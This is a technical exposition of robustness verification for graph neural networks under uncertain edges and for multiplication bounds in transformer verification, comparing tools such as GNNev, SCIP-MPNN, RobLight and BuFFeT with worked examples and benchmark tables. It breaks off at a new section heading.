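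### Features and edges together

Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff allow both features and edges to be uncertain at the same time, over several message-passing steps and with any element-wise activation function. Their method propagates a set of matrices through the network. An ordinary zonotope could represent the uncertain features, but not their products with uncertain edges.

Suppose a feature is 1 + 0.1γ and an edge has the weight 0.5 + 0.5α, where γ and α lie between −1 and 1. The edge is absent at α = −1 and present at α = 1. The message across it is

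(0.5 + 0.5α)(1 + 0.1γ) = 0.5 + 0.5α + 0.05γ + 0.05αγ.

An ordinary zonotope has no place for αγ and would replace it with a new, independent unknown. A polynomial zonotope keeps the term by storing the powers of the unknowns that belong to each vector. In the matrix version, the centre C and the generators G_i and B_j are matrices:

C + Σ_i (α₁^(E₁ᵢ) · α₂^(E₂ᵢ) · …) G_i + Σ_j β_j B_j

The whole numbers E₁ᵢ, E₂ᵢ and so on are the stored powers, and the β_j are independent error terms. To multiply two such sets, the verifier multiplies their matrices and adds the powers. The product is exact as long as every unknown remains identifiable, so when an error term enters a product, the verifier must store it as a named unknown too.

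A graph convolution then takes five steps:

1. Write the adjacency matrix with one unknown for each uncertain edge.
2. Add the self-loops and sum each row to get the degrees. This is linear and therefore exact.
3. Enclose the inverse square root of each uncertain degree between two parallel lines, using a new unknown for the error.
4. Multiply the matrices to get the normalised message-passing matrix, which is the same for every layer.
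5. Multiply this matrix by the node features and the learned weights, again exactly.

The verifier then approximates the activation function by a polynomial and adds one error term per neuron. Error also comes from step 3, from allowing an uncertain edge to have any weight between 0 and 1, and from merging small generators to save memory.

The representation can also express relations between edges. For example, if two edges have weights 0.5 + 0.5α and 0.5 − 0.5α, only the first is present at α = 1 and only the second at α = −1. Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff suggest using such constraints to model budgets, though the edges in their experiments vary independently.

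### Three nodes and one uncertain edge

In a one-feature version of an example by Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, the graph is a triangle in which the edge between nodes 1 and 3 is uncertain. Node 1 holds x = 1 + 0.1γ, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the other two nodes hold 1. The network has two graph convolutions with weight 1 and no activation function.

The uncertain edge has the weight a = 0.5 + 0.5α. Node 2 always has degree 3, counting its self-loop, while nodes 1 and 3 have degree 2 + a = 2.5 + 0.5α. Between degrees 2 and 3, the inverse square root lies within 0.005 of a straight line, so the verifier uses

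s₁ = 0.637 − 0.065α + 0.005β₁  
s₃ = 0.637 − 0.065α + 0.005β₃

for nodes 1 and 3. Node 3 receives x from node 1 with weight a·s₁·s₃, receives 1 from node 2 with weight s₃/√3, and gives its own feature the weight s₃². After the first step it holds

h₃ = a·s₁·s₃·x + s₃/√3 + s₃².

The verifier computes h₁ and h₂ in the same way and repeats the step with these new features. The final value of node 3 is a polynomial in α, β₁, β₃ and γ. Its range can be compared with the true values and with interval arithmetic:

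| Method | Output of node 3 |
|---|---|
| Each graph separately, edge absent | 0.907 to 0.940 |
| Each graph separately, edge present | 0.967 to 1.033 |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.874 to 1.051 |
| Intervals | 0.544 to 1.944 |

If the property requires the output to stay above 0.8, only the polynomial zonotope is tight enough to prove it. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the weight a·s₁·s₃, which would require the edge to be present in a but absent from both degrees. The polynomial zonotope gives the true maximum of 1/3 because the same α appears in all three factors.

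The polynomial range is about 40 per cent wider than the span of the true values. In this example, all the excess comes from approximating the inverse square root with a straight line. Fractional edge weights only add values between the two true ranges, so they don't widen the overall span. A curve would fit better than a line but would add more terms. In one case that Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff plot, the error falls from 0.024 for a line to 0.006 for a quadratic and 0.001 for a cubic.

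A real verifier must also find the range of the final polynomial, which is difficult with many unknowns. It can first enclose the set in an ordinary zonotope, which may widen the bounds a little more.

### Run time and tightness

Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff tested the method on the protein datasets Enzymes and Proteins and on the Cora citation network. The protein graphs have 4 to 238 nodes. Most of the neural networks had three message-passing steps and 64 hidden features per node. Up to 5 per cent of a graph's edges were uncertain, but a fixed spanning tree kept every graph connected.

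Nine uncertain edges give 512 possible graphs, and verifying them all together took 96 per cent less time than verifying each one separately. The advantage grows with the number of uncertain edges, because each additional edge doubles the number of graphs to enumerate, while the new method's computation grows polynomially, though the degree of the polynomial is high. With h uncertain edges, the normalised matrix can have on the order of h³ terms, and each message-passing step multiplies the number of terms by that amount again. The computation therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps.

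The table shows results for ten networks on Enzymes. The second column compares the size of the output set, per dimension, with its size when the inverse square root error is left out.

| Message-passing steps | Relative size | Graphs verified | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 92% | 3 s |
| 3 | 1.13 | 90% | 53 s |
| 5 | 1.22 | 74% | 185 s |
| 10 | 2.06 | 54% | 399 s |

So the degree normalisation is a minor source of error at the usual two or three steps, but the relative size doesn't measure the errors from activation functions or fractional edges. The falling verification rate is also hard to interpret, because each row is a different trained network and the deeper ones may be less robust.

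The feature changes in these tests were limited to 0.001 after normalisation because counterexamples were easy to find at larger radii. Cora's features are binary, so they were not varied. On that dataset, discarding nodes that could no longer affect the result made verification up to seven times faster.

### Attention-based graph networks

All these methods assume that the weight of a message depends only on the edges. In a graph attention network, it also depends on the node features, because each node computes attention scores for its neighbours and applies softmax to them. Even with fixed edges, the verifier must handle the same products and divisions as in a transformer. If an edge is uncertain, a term may also disappear from the softmax denominator, which changes the weights of all the other neighbours.

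Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska chose a message-passing architecture more general than the graph convolutional network, partly because it can represent the functions that graph attention networks compute. Verifying a trained attention network would still require bounding its softmax or converting the network into an equivalent one without softmax.

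## How are exact answers computed when edges may change?

An exact method runs until it either proves that the prediction stays the same on every permitted graph or finds one on which it changes. Approximate methods such as polynomial zonotopes instead compute one lower bound on the margin for all permitted graphs, and a negative bound doesn't show whether the prediction can change. Three tools give exact answers for message-passing networks with uncertain edges. SCIP-MPNN (2024) and GNNev (2025) translate the problem into a mixed-integer program for a general-purpose solver, while RobLight (2025) runs its own search.

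### Why edge budgets make the problem NP-complete

Deciding whether a successful attack exists within an edge budget is NP-complete, so no exact method can be fast on every input unless P = NP, which few researchers believe. Checking a proposed attack takes only one run of the network. To show that finding one is hard, *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* starts from subset sum, the problem of choosing some of the positive whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ that add up to exactly t.

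In the corresponding graph, a node v has n + 1 incoming edges. One comes from a node with the feature −t and the others from nodes with the features s₁, …, sₙ. The attacker may delete up to n edges, so at least one always remains. If S is the sum of the features that still reach v, the first layer computes max(S, 0) and max(−S, 0). The second layer adds these two numbers, which gives |S|, and outputs the class scores

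f₁ = 1/2 and f₂ = |S|.

Since S is a whole number, the network predicts class 1 only if S = 0, meaning the remaining numbers add up to t. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 8, S starts at 6 and the network predicts class 2. Deleting the edge that carries the 6 gives S = 0 and changes the prediction. If the target is 7, no deletion changes the prediction, because no selection of these numbers adds up to 7.

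The same small network works for every such puzzle, and only the graph changes. The proof for mean aggregation also uses one fixed network, but the proof for the maximum needs a network that grows with the puzzle. The budget, which limits how many edges an attacker may change, must also grow, because with a fixed budget of three edges, for example, the number of altered graphs grows only as the cube of the number of fragile edges, and a verifier could check them one by one.

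### The constraint encoding

The mixed-integer program describes an unknown altered graph together with everything the network computes on it. Each fragile edge from u to v has a binary variable p_uv, which is 1 if the attacker changes that edge. The budgets then become linear constraints:

Σ p_uv ≤ Δ, summed over all fragile edges  
Σ_u p_uv ≤ δ_v, for every node v

Let a_uv be 1 if the edge between u and v exists after the attack and 0 otherwise. For a fragile edge of the original graph, a_uv = 1 − p_uv. For a fragile pair without an edge, a_uv = p_uv. For all other pairs, a_uv is constant.

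The message across the edge is z = a·h, where h is a feature of node u. Both factors may be unknown, but because a is either 0 or 1, four linear inequalities describe the product exactly. If h lies between L and U, they are

z ≥ L·a, z ≤ U·a, z ≤ h − L(1 − a), z ≥ h − U(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces z = 0, which cancels the message, and setting a = 1 forces z = h. The same a appears in every layer, so an edge can't exist in one layer and be missing in the next.

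With sum aggregation, node v adds up its incoming messages, and the learned matrices turn its own features and this sum into the input of the ReLU. Each unstable ReLU then needs one more binary variable and the four inequalities from the first section. The last constraint states the attacker's goal, that some other class scores at least as high as the predicted class c:

max { y_i : i ≠ c } ≥ y_c

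If no assignment satisfies all the constraints, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, the solver's assignment is a counterexample, and its values for the variables p_uv show which edges to change.

Liu and colleagues use this goal in GNNev. For SCIP-MPNN, Hojny and colleagues instead minimise the margin against only one other class, the next in numerical order, and stop the solver once the sign of the minimum is certain. This property is weaker, because in a network with seven classes a positive result leaves five other classes unchecked.

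The limits L and U affect the solver's speed because it begins by letting the binary variables take fractional values. Suppose h = 4 and a = 0.5. With L = 3 and U = 5, the inequalities keep z between 1.5 and 2.5. With the looser limits 0 and 10, z can be anything from 0 to 4, so the solver has to split more cases before it can rule out an attack.

### Means and maxima

With sum aggregation and fixed features, deleting an edge changes the sum by the same amount whichever other edges are deleted. If a node's neighbours have the values 2, 4 and 9, deleting the edge to the 2 always lowers the sum by 2. With mean or max aggregation, the effect can depend on which other edges remain. Deleting the edge to the 2 raises the mean from 5 to 6.5 if the edge to the 9 remains, but from 3 to 4 if the attacker has already deleted that edge. Deleting the edge to the 4 doesn't change the maximum while the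 edge to the 9 remains, but lowers it from 4 to 2 once that edge is gone.

The encoding of the mean therefore needs the node's degree as another unknown:

degree · mean = Σ z

This multiplies two unknowns, and the four inequalities above don't apply because the degree can take more than two values. For the maximum, the solver has to determine which neighbour supplies the largest value, which adds cases. A cancelled message counts as 0, which doesn't affect the maximum if no feature is negative, as is true after a ReLU.

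GNNev was the first exact verifier to support all three aggregations. Liu and colleagues measured these mean times per node for networks with three message-passing layers, when the attacker could delete two edges:

| Dataset | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 8 s | 20 s | 32 s |
| Citeseer | 10 s | 28 s | 15 s |

The networks in each row had different trained weights, so the aggregation function may not explain the whole difference.

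### Bounds that use the budget

Hojny and colleagues compute tighter bounds by accounting for the attacker's budget, a technique they call topology-based bounds tightening. Suppose three messages reach a node, with values in [1, 2], [3, 4] and [−2, −1], and the attacker may delete one edge. Plain interval arithmetic ignores this budget and allows any number of the edges to be deleted. The lowest possible sum is then −2, from keeping only the negative message, and the highest is 6, from keeping only the two positive ones.

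With a budget of one deletion, the attacker can't remove both positive messages. The lowest sum with all three edges is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, and deleting the edge with the message in [3, 4] reduces it to −1. The highest sum is still 6, because reaching it takes only one deletion. So the range shrinks from [−2, 6] to [−1, 6].

In general, the verifier adds up the lower limits of the original messages, then makes the edge changes that reduce this total most, up to the budget. Deleting an edge subtracts its message's lower limit, and adding an edge adds the new message's lower limit. The verifier can find the worst selection by sorting the possible changes by their effect on the total.

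Liu and colleagues extended the idea to the other two aggregations. A budget-aware bound on the maximum needs only a few case distinctions. For the mean, they fix the number of deletions and additions, find the extreme sum for those numbers, divide by the resulting degree and repeat this for every split of the budget. For the three messages above, the ranges are:

| Aggregation | Ignoring the budget | One deletion |
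|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2 to 6 | −1 to 6 |
| Maximum | −2 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Mean | −2 to 4 | −0.5 to 3 |

The static version computes these limits once, before the solver starts. The aggressive version recomputes them at every step of the branch-and-bound search, using the edges the solver has already fixed. If the solver deletes the edge with the message in [1, 2], the budget is used up and the sum must lie in [1, 3]. If it keeps that edge and the one with the message in [3, 4], only the edge with the negative message can be deleted, and the sum lies in [2, 6]. In both cases, a ReLU applied to this sum becomes stable and needs no further splitting.

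The gain can be larger when the attacker may also add edges. Hojny and colleagues give an example with three neighbours, three possible new neighbours and a budget of three changes. The plain range is [−9, 9]. The static version narrows it to [−4, 9], and the aggressive version narrows it to [−1, 4] once the search has fixed four of the edges.

Both versions treat each node separately, so the limits for two nodes may each allow for the attacker using the whole global budget at that node. This makes the limits for deeper layers looser. The final answer is still exact because the program also contains the budget constraint.

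### SCIP-MPNN on proteins and molecules

Hojny and colleagues tested graph classification on Enzymes, whose protein graphs have 33 nodes on average, and on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules with 18 nodes on average. The networks had three message-passing layers with 16 hidden features per node, and the attacker could add and delete edges. Each instance combined one graph with a global budget of 1 to 10 per cent of its edges and had a two-hour time limit. Hojny and colleagues ran the program in the open-source solver SCIP and the commercial solver Gurobi. The aggressive version needs constraints that hold only in one part of the search tree, which Gurobi doesn't support.

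| Solver and bounds | Enzymes, solved of 5,915 | Mean time | MUTAG, solved of 1,589 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP, ignoring the budget | 5,579 | 606 s | 1,575 | 680 s |
| SCIP, static | 5,831 | 231 s | 1,589 | 196 s |
| SCIP, aggressive | 5,817 | 246 s | 1,589 | 208 s |
| Gurobi, ignoring the budget | 5,892 | 86 s | 1,589 | 35 s |
| Gurobi, static | 5,895 | 75 s | 1,589 | 60 s |

Static tightening made SCIP about three times faster and let it solve 266 more instances. The aggressive version was slightly slower overall, but it reduced the mean time on the 44 robust MUTAG instances from 336 to 238 seconds. Tighter bounds help most on robust instances, because the solver has to rule out every attack. On non-robust instances, it only has to find one attack, and extra constraints can slow that search. This is also why static tightening slowed Gurobi on MUTAG, where nearly all instances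 were non-robust.

For the 44 robust MUTAG instances, Hojny and colleagues also computed even tighter limits by solving two linear programs for each variable, one for each end of its range. This took 6,045 seconds per instance on average and barely shortened the time needed to solve the main program, from 336 seconds with static limits to 332 seconds.

The solution rates are high partly because the perturbation set is narrow. In these tests, nodes with the highest degree in the graph had a local budget of two, nodes with one edge fewer had a budget of one, and all others had none. An undirected edge counts towards the budgets at both ends, so the attacker could only alter edges between nodes in the first two groups. The share of Enzymes instances that the static version solved in SCIP fell from 99 to 85 per cent when the local budgets rose by one, and to 68 per cent when they rose by two.

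Hojny and colleagues left 85 Enzymes and 291 MUTAG instances out of the table because the solvers' results were inconsistent. A bug in Gurobi made it report some programs as infeasible even though SCIP had found a solution. A workaround avoided the bug but often led Gurobi to return solutions that slightly violated the constraints. Gurobi's developers have since fixed the bug. In GNNev's encoding, "infeasible" means "robust", so wrongly reporting a program as infeasible would produce a false certificate of robustness.

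Node classification was much easier. For two-layer networks on Cora and Citeseer, where the attacker could delete up to ten edges in total and five per node, every method reached an answer for every node, in less than half a second on average. Ignoring the budget was at least as fast as static tightening because the programs were small.

### Working backwards from the target node

The first layer of the network involves far more nodes than the last because neighbourhoods grow quickly with distance from the target. GNNev therefore adds layers to the program in reverse order. It first computes budget-aware limits for every layer, then encodes only the last layer and the attacker's goal. At this stage, the features entering the last layer can take any values within their limits.

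If this small program has no solution, the prediction is robust, because adding constraints can't create new solutions. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and solves the larger program. The final program contains every layer, so its answer is exact.

Suppose the margin at the target is 0.5 plus the sum of the three messages above, and the attacker may delete one edge in the whole graph. Using only the last layer, the solver finds a possible failure: the attacker deletes the edge with the message in [3, 4], the other two messages take their lowest values, 1 and −2, and the margin is −0.5. But suppose those two messages are 2 and −1 in the original graph, and each reaches its lowest value only if the attacker deletes an edge further away. The budget doesn't allow a second deletion, so once GNNev adds the previous layer, the lowest possible margin is positive and the solver finds no failure.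 If the constant in the margin were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the last layer alone would have been enough to rule out a failure.

Gurobi keeps the extra constraints it derived in earlier rounds, a feature called incremental solving. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the layer-by-layer procedure reduced mean run times by 4 to 24 per cent compared with solving the full program at once. It helped most with robust nodes, and was faster for 82 per cent of them with mean aggregation on Citeseer.

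### GNNev on citation and fraud networks

For a direct comparison with SCIP-MPNN, Liu and colleagues used sum aggregation, allowed only deletions and checked the same single rival class. Both tools called the same version of Gurobi on one processor core, with a limit of 300 seconds per node. They ran SCIP-MPNN with and without static tightening and counted whichever was faster for each node. These are the mean times for three layers:

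| Dataset and budget | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 deletions | 5.1 s | 13.9 s |
| Cora, 10 deletions | 8.1 s | 13.9 s |
| Citeseer, 2 deletions | 6.8 s | 9.6 s |
| Citeseer, 10 deletions | 9.5 s | 10.3 s |

GNNev's advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With 50 deletions on Citeseer, it solved 3,295 of the 3,312 nodes, while SCIP-MPNN solved 3,305. For two layers on Cora, their mean times were nearly equal.

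They also ran GNNev on two fraud datasets, Amazon and Yelp, checking every rival class. GNNev settled most nodes within the time limit, though it slowed down for maximum aggregation with budgets above five and for sum aggregation on both fraud datasets. The range of possible scores helps to explain the slowdown with sums. The following table gives the average width of the final score intervals for three layers and one deletion, with budget-aware limits:

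| Dataset | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 92 | 51 | 42 |
| Citeseer | 52 | 33 | 26 |
| Amazon | 2,009 | 526 | 227 |
| Yelp | 712 | 111 | 12 |

Without the budget, the interval for sums on Yelp would be about 7,880 wide. Even the tightened intervals are large, so the solver still needs a lot of computation in difficult cases.

In a separate test of edge addition, the attacker could add only one sampled edge per node. GNNev solved every case on Cora, Amazon and Yelp. On Citeseer with maximum aggregation, it left 2 nodes undecided with a budget of one, 78 with a budget of five and 152 with a budget of ten.

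Networks with mean aggregation were the least robust to edge deletions on Cora, Citeseer and Amazon, and to edge additions on Amazon and Yelp. They were also among the most accurate, so choosing a network by accuracy alone could have led to a less robust one.

### A search with quick partial tests

RobLight doesn't use a general solver. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* describes a search in which a quick test examines a partly decided graph and returns "attack", "no attack" or "unknown". The test takes polynomial time and has two parts:

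1. It leaves every undecided edge as it was in the original graph and runs the network once. If the prediction changes, this graph is an attack.
2. It propagates intervals through the network for all the remaining possibilities. If the predicted class always scores highest, there is no attack.

If neither part is conclusive, RobLight picks an undecided edge and examines both the case where the attacker changes it, which uses one unit of the budget, and the case where it stays the same. When no budget or no undecided edge remains, only one graph is left to check, so running the network once gives the answer. The search is therefore exact even though the quick test is incomplete.

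Suppose three fixed messages of 2, 4 and −1 reach the target, the margin is 0.5 plus their sum, and the attacker may delete one edge. Intervals that ignore the budget allow a sum as low as −1 and a margin as low as −0.5, so the test returns "unknown". RobLight then splits on the edge that carries the 4. If the attacker deletes it, the budget is used up and the margin is 1.5. If the edge stays, the sum is at least 4 − 1 = 3 and the margin is at least 3.5. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves robustness.

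RobLight speeds up the search by storing and reusing results for nodes that an edge change doesn't affect, since each change affects only nearby nodes. It also decides the edges closest to the target first, because they usually have the largest effect, and tries changing each edge before leaving it unchanged.

With sum or mean aggregation, RobLight also multiplies the features by the learned weights before aggregating them. This tightens the bounds because they then reflect that an uncertain edge carries either all of a neighbour's features or none. The reordering doesn't work for max aggregation, which was the slowest for RobLight in the node classification tests.

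On Cora with sum aggregation, calls to the quick test averaged about 2^(0.29(k + 1)), where k is the number of fragile edges. For 20 fragile edges, that is around 70 calls, compared with about two million for a full search tree. Turning off all the optimisations raised the mean time from 0.002 to 5.1 seconds, counting only nodes that every variant could solve. Budget-aware bounds made almost no difference. They would have settled the example above at once, but computing them takes extra time in every call.

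### The tools on the same networks

Hojny and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested networks with two or three layers. RobLight's developers used four, pointing out that no earlier tool had performed consistently beyond three. All three tools can run with sum aggregation, deletions only and a single rival class. The table shows how many of Cora's 2,708 nodes each tool settled within 300 seconds for a network with four layers and 32 hidden features per node:

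| Deletions allowed | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,708 | 2,228 | 2,699 |
| 2 | 2,708 | 1,946 | 2,560 |
| 5 | 2,708 | 1,656 | 1,937 |
| 10 | 2,688 | 1,679 | 1,716 |

Across all four budgets, RobLight took a mean of 0.36 seconds on the nodes it solved, compared with 27 seconds for GNNev and 54 for SCIP-MPNN. Both older tools still solved most of these three-layer cases. SCIP-MPNN solved more nodes than GNNev, unlike in most of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues. This time SCIP-MPNN ran on SCIP instead of Gurobi, and each tool had only 8 gigabytes of memory, but the experiments don't show what caused the difference.

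The row for one deletion shows how much overhead a general solver can add. Cora has 5,429 edges, so trying each deletion separately would take at most 5,430 runs of the network, including one on the original graph. GNNev still left 480 nodes undecided at this budget. It would have been useful to compare it with plain enumeration at the smallest budgets.

When all rival classes are considered, the same four budgets on Cora give 10,832 cases for each aggregation. RobLight solved 10,826 for the sum, 10,813 for the maximum and 10,832 for the mean, while GNNev solved 8,122, 7,092 and 7,473 respectively. RobLight is quickest when an attack exists, because its single run of the network often finds one. GNNev is usually faster at proving robustness than at finding attacks.

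RobLight can also compute a node's robustness radius, the largest number of deletions that never changes its class. For sum aggregation on Cora, 580 of the 2,708 nodes had a radius of zero, meaning one deletion could change the prediction. Another 1,447 kept their class whatever edges the attacker deleted. The search timed out on 17 nodes, with a limit of 600 seconds per node.

For graph classification, RobLight and SCIP-MPNN both support sum aggregation with edge additions and deletions. On networks with four message-passing layers, RobLight solved all 1,128 MUTAG cases and 3,385 of 3,600 Enzymes cases, while SCIP-MPNN solved 478 and 672. Most of RobLight's answers were attacks, and only 58 of the MUTAG cases and 559 of the Enzymes cases were certificates. When the total and per-node budgets were both five changes, RobLight certified no molecules.

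### Larger budgets and dense graphs

The number of permitted graphs grows quickly with the budget. With 20 fragile edges, a budget of 3 allows 1,351 graphs and a budget of 10 allows 616,666. A larger budget also makes the budget-aware limits less useful, because the attacker can remove more of the messages that keep a sum within its range.

A larger budget doesn't always make the problem harder. It often makes an attack easy to find, so the hardest cases tend to be those where the prediction is still robust but the bounds can't prove it. Raising the budget also has no effect once it exceeds the number of fragile edges that can influence the target. On Cora, where nodes have two incoming edges on average, GNNev's mean time for two-layer networks was the same with budgets of 10 and 50 deletions.

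Dense graphs have far more edges within reach of each node. Amazon has about 29 edges per node, so a few message-passing steps can reach a large part of the graph. For both Amazon and Yelp, Liu and colleagues tested only nodes that 2 to 200 other nodes could influence within three steps. The success rates on these datasets therefore don't apply to well-connected accounts, which may be the ones a fraud investigator cares about most.

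Allowing any edge to be added creates the same difficulty even in a sparse graph. Liu and colleagues say that the size of the fragile set limits their method in practice, and they propose heuristic search and distributed computing as remedies.

RobLight also keeps all node features fixed. The mixed-integer encodings can let features and edges vary together, but Hojny and colleagues varied only edges in their experiments, and the GNNev results also concern edge budgets. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* reports no known exact results for networks with more than four layers or more than 32 hidden features per node.

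## How are multiplication and division bounded in a vision transformer?

Up to the first attention scores, linear bounds lose nothing. Take again the image patch whose two pixels, p₁ and p₂, give the token entries p₁ + p₂ and p₁ − p₂, and let each pixel vary between −0.5 and 0.5. Let the query be the first entry and the key the second:

q = p₁ + p₂ and k = p₁ − p₂

Both range from −1 to 1. Queries and keys in a real model combine hundreds of pixel values, but in the first layer they are still linear in those values if no layer normalisation comes before them.

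The token's attention score with itself is qk = p₁² − p₂², which lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Linear bound propagation cannot represent squares, so the verifier has to bound the product above and below by linear functions of q and k, which makes its bounds approximate from this step on.

### Four planes around a product

Suppose the verifier already knows that q lies between l_q and u_q, and k between l_k and u_k. Then q − l_q and u_k − k are never negative, so neither is their product:

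(q − l_q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out and rearranging gives an upper bound on qk that is linear in q and k. The other three combinations of limits give one more upper bound and two lower bounds:

qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k  
qk ≤ l_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·l_k  
qk ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k  
qk ≥ u_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·u_k

Each bound is a plane over the rectangle of possible values of q and k. The gap between the first plane and the true product is (q − l_q)(u_k − k), which is zero along two edges of the rectangle and largest at the corner that touches neither edge.

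The same four inequalities are exact for a message across an uncertain edge of a graph. One factor is either 0 or 1, so every possible point lies on a side of the rectangle, where the planes touch the product. Queries and keys can take any value inside the rectangle, so a gap remains between the planes and the product.

The gap between each of the four planes and the true product averages half the width of q's range times half the width of k's. If queries and keys have 16 entries that each vary by ±0.1, the bound on each product is off by 0.01 on average. The score adds up 16 of these products and divides by √16, so its bound is off by 0.04 on average. If the entries vary by ±1 instead, the average error is 4, which is 100 times as large. Small perturbations are therefore much easier to handle in the first layer, but the ranges widen in deeper layers. The same kind of plane also bounds the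 later products of softmax weights and values.

### What a fixed plane loses

When q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the two upper planes are q − k + 1 and −q + k + 1. The table compares them with the product at the four corners of the square, together with the plane halfway between them:

| q | k | Product | q − k + 1 | −q + k + 1 | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
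| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At q = 1 and k = −1, the first plane is 4 too high and the second is exact. At q = −1 and k = 1, the errors are swapped. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced these bounds for transformers in 2020, always used the first plane because no other plane has a smaller average gap, but the second plane has the same average gap.

The ideal upper bound would be the lower of the two planes at each point. That bound has a crease where the planes cross, so it is not linear. A verifier could carry both planes backwards through the network, but as Liu, Zhang and Zhao point out, the number of bounds would grow exponentially.

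In the two-pixel example, q − k equals 2p₂, so the first plane becomes 1 + 2p₂ and the second becomes 1 − 2p₂. Both reach a maximum of 2, which is worse than the bound of 1 from plain intervals. In the halfway plane, p₂ cancels, which gives a bound of 1. This is still four times the true maximum of 0.25, because the planes must hold over the whole square, while the pixels can only produce pairs (q, k) in a diamond inside it.

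### Planes with an adjustable slope

Any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also valid. Shi, Jin and colleagues therefore gave every product a parameter α between 0 and 1 and used the plane

α·(first plane) + (1 − α)·(second plane),

with a separate parameter for the lower planes. The verifier tunes these parameters by gradient ascent to raise the final bound on the margin, as it does with the free slopes of ReLUs.

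Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, explain why minimizing the average gap is the wrong goal. (Abstract interpretation means computing with sets that contain all the true values.) A proof succeeds or fails at the input where the margin is smallest. A plane tight at that input and loose elsewhere is better than one with a small average gap, but nobody knows beforehand which input that is. So it makes sense to tune the planes for each verification task.

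They tested the mixed planes and an alternative that starts from a curved bound. On the square from −1 to 1, the curved upper bound is

qk ≤ 1 − (q − k)²/2.

The curved bound is exact at all four corners, and its average gap is 2/3 instead of 1. Linear bound propagation can't use a curved bound directly, but every plane tangent to this one lies on or above it and is therefore a valid upper bound. The verifier can use such a plane and tune the point of contact.

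For a single product, the tangent planes give looser upper bounds than the mixed planes. On this square, the tangent planes have the form 1 + s²/2 + s(q − k), while the mixed planes have the form 1 + s(q − k) with s between −1 and 1. At the same slope, the tangent plane is higher by s²/2. Tangent planes with steeper slopes are never below the lower of the two original planes at any point on the square.

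The experiments mostly agree with this. Huang and colleagues used small transformers that classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews and of film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They took 20 correctly classified texts from each dataset, perturbed one word vector at a time, and searched for the largest perturbation they could certify. These are the average radii in Euclidean distance:

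| Dataset and layers | Fixed plane | Tangent planes | Mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.307 | 0.318 | 0.323 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.142 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.468 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.271 | 0.273 | 0.279 |

Mixed planes raised the average radius by 0.5 to 9 per cent in all four of these cases, but a single query on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds instead of 21. The mixed planes include the fixed one as a special case, so with perfect tuning they would never give a smaller radius. The fixed plane still gave a larger radius on a few texts because the tuning can get stuck in a local optimum.

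### Treating the choice of plane as a ReLU

BuFFeT, the tool that Liu, Zhang and Zhao built, reaches the same mixed planes by a different route. If A and B are the values of the two upper planes, the lower one is

min(A, B) = A − max(A − B, 0).

The last term is a ReLU, so a verifier can relax it with the usual lower line α(A − B), where α lies between 0 and 1, which gives (1 − α)A + αB. Setting α = 0 gives A, the fixed plane of Shi, Zhang and colleagues, and α = 1 gives B, the other plane. Verifiers can therefore apply the large body of work on relaxing ReLUs to products.

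One version of the tool, r-BuFFeT, borrows a quick rule from that work. If the ReLU's input ranges from l to u, the rule sets α to 1 when u is further from zero than l, and to 0 when l is further. However, over any rectangle, A − B extends equally far on both sides of zero (from −4 to 4 on the square above), so the rule always ends in a tie. The two planes have equal average gaps for the same reason. The measured differences between r-BuFFeT and the fixed plane presumably come from how the program computes the ranges or breaks ties.

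The other version, o-BuFFeT, tunes every α by gradient descent and stops as soon as the bound on the margin is positive. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 tasks each. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers. On one-layer models, the tool did about as well as the fixed plane or slightly better. On six-layer models, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times as large as the fixed plane's with r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 times with o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT, the largest ratio was about 2.7. These are maximums, not averages. The tool clearly helps more on deeper models, since each layer adds planes for the verifier to improve.

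Tuning is slow. The following are mean times for finding the largest certified radius on the SST dataset:

| Model | Fixed plane | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Some of this time may be avoidable. In one task, o-BuFFeT started from random values of α and needed around 600 steps just to match the fixed plane. Huang and colleagues start their mixed planes close to the fixed plane, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao suggest doing the same in future.

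In a smaller test, on a three-layer model with a fixed perturbation radius, tuned planes improved the bound on the margin by only 0.5 per cent on average. A tighter bound on softmax improved it by 1.2 per cent, and the two together improved it by 1.6 per cent. So the products are only one source of error, and at least in this test they were not the largest.

### Zonotopes for dot products

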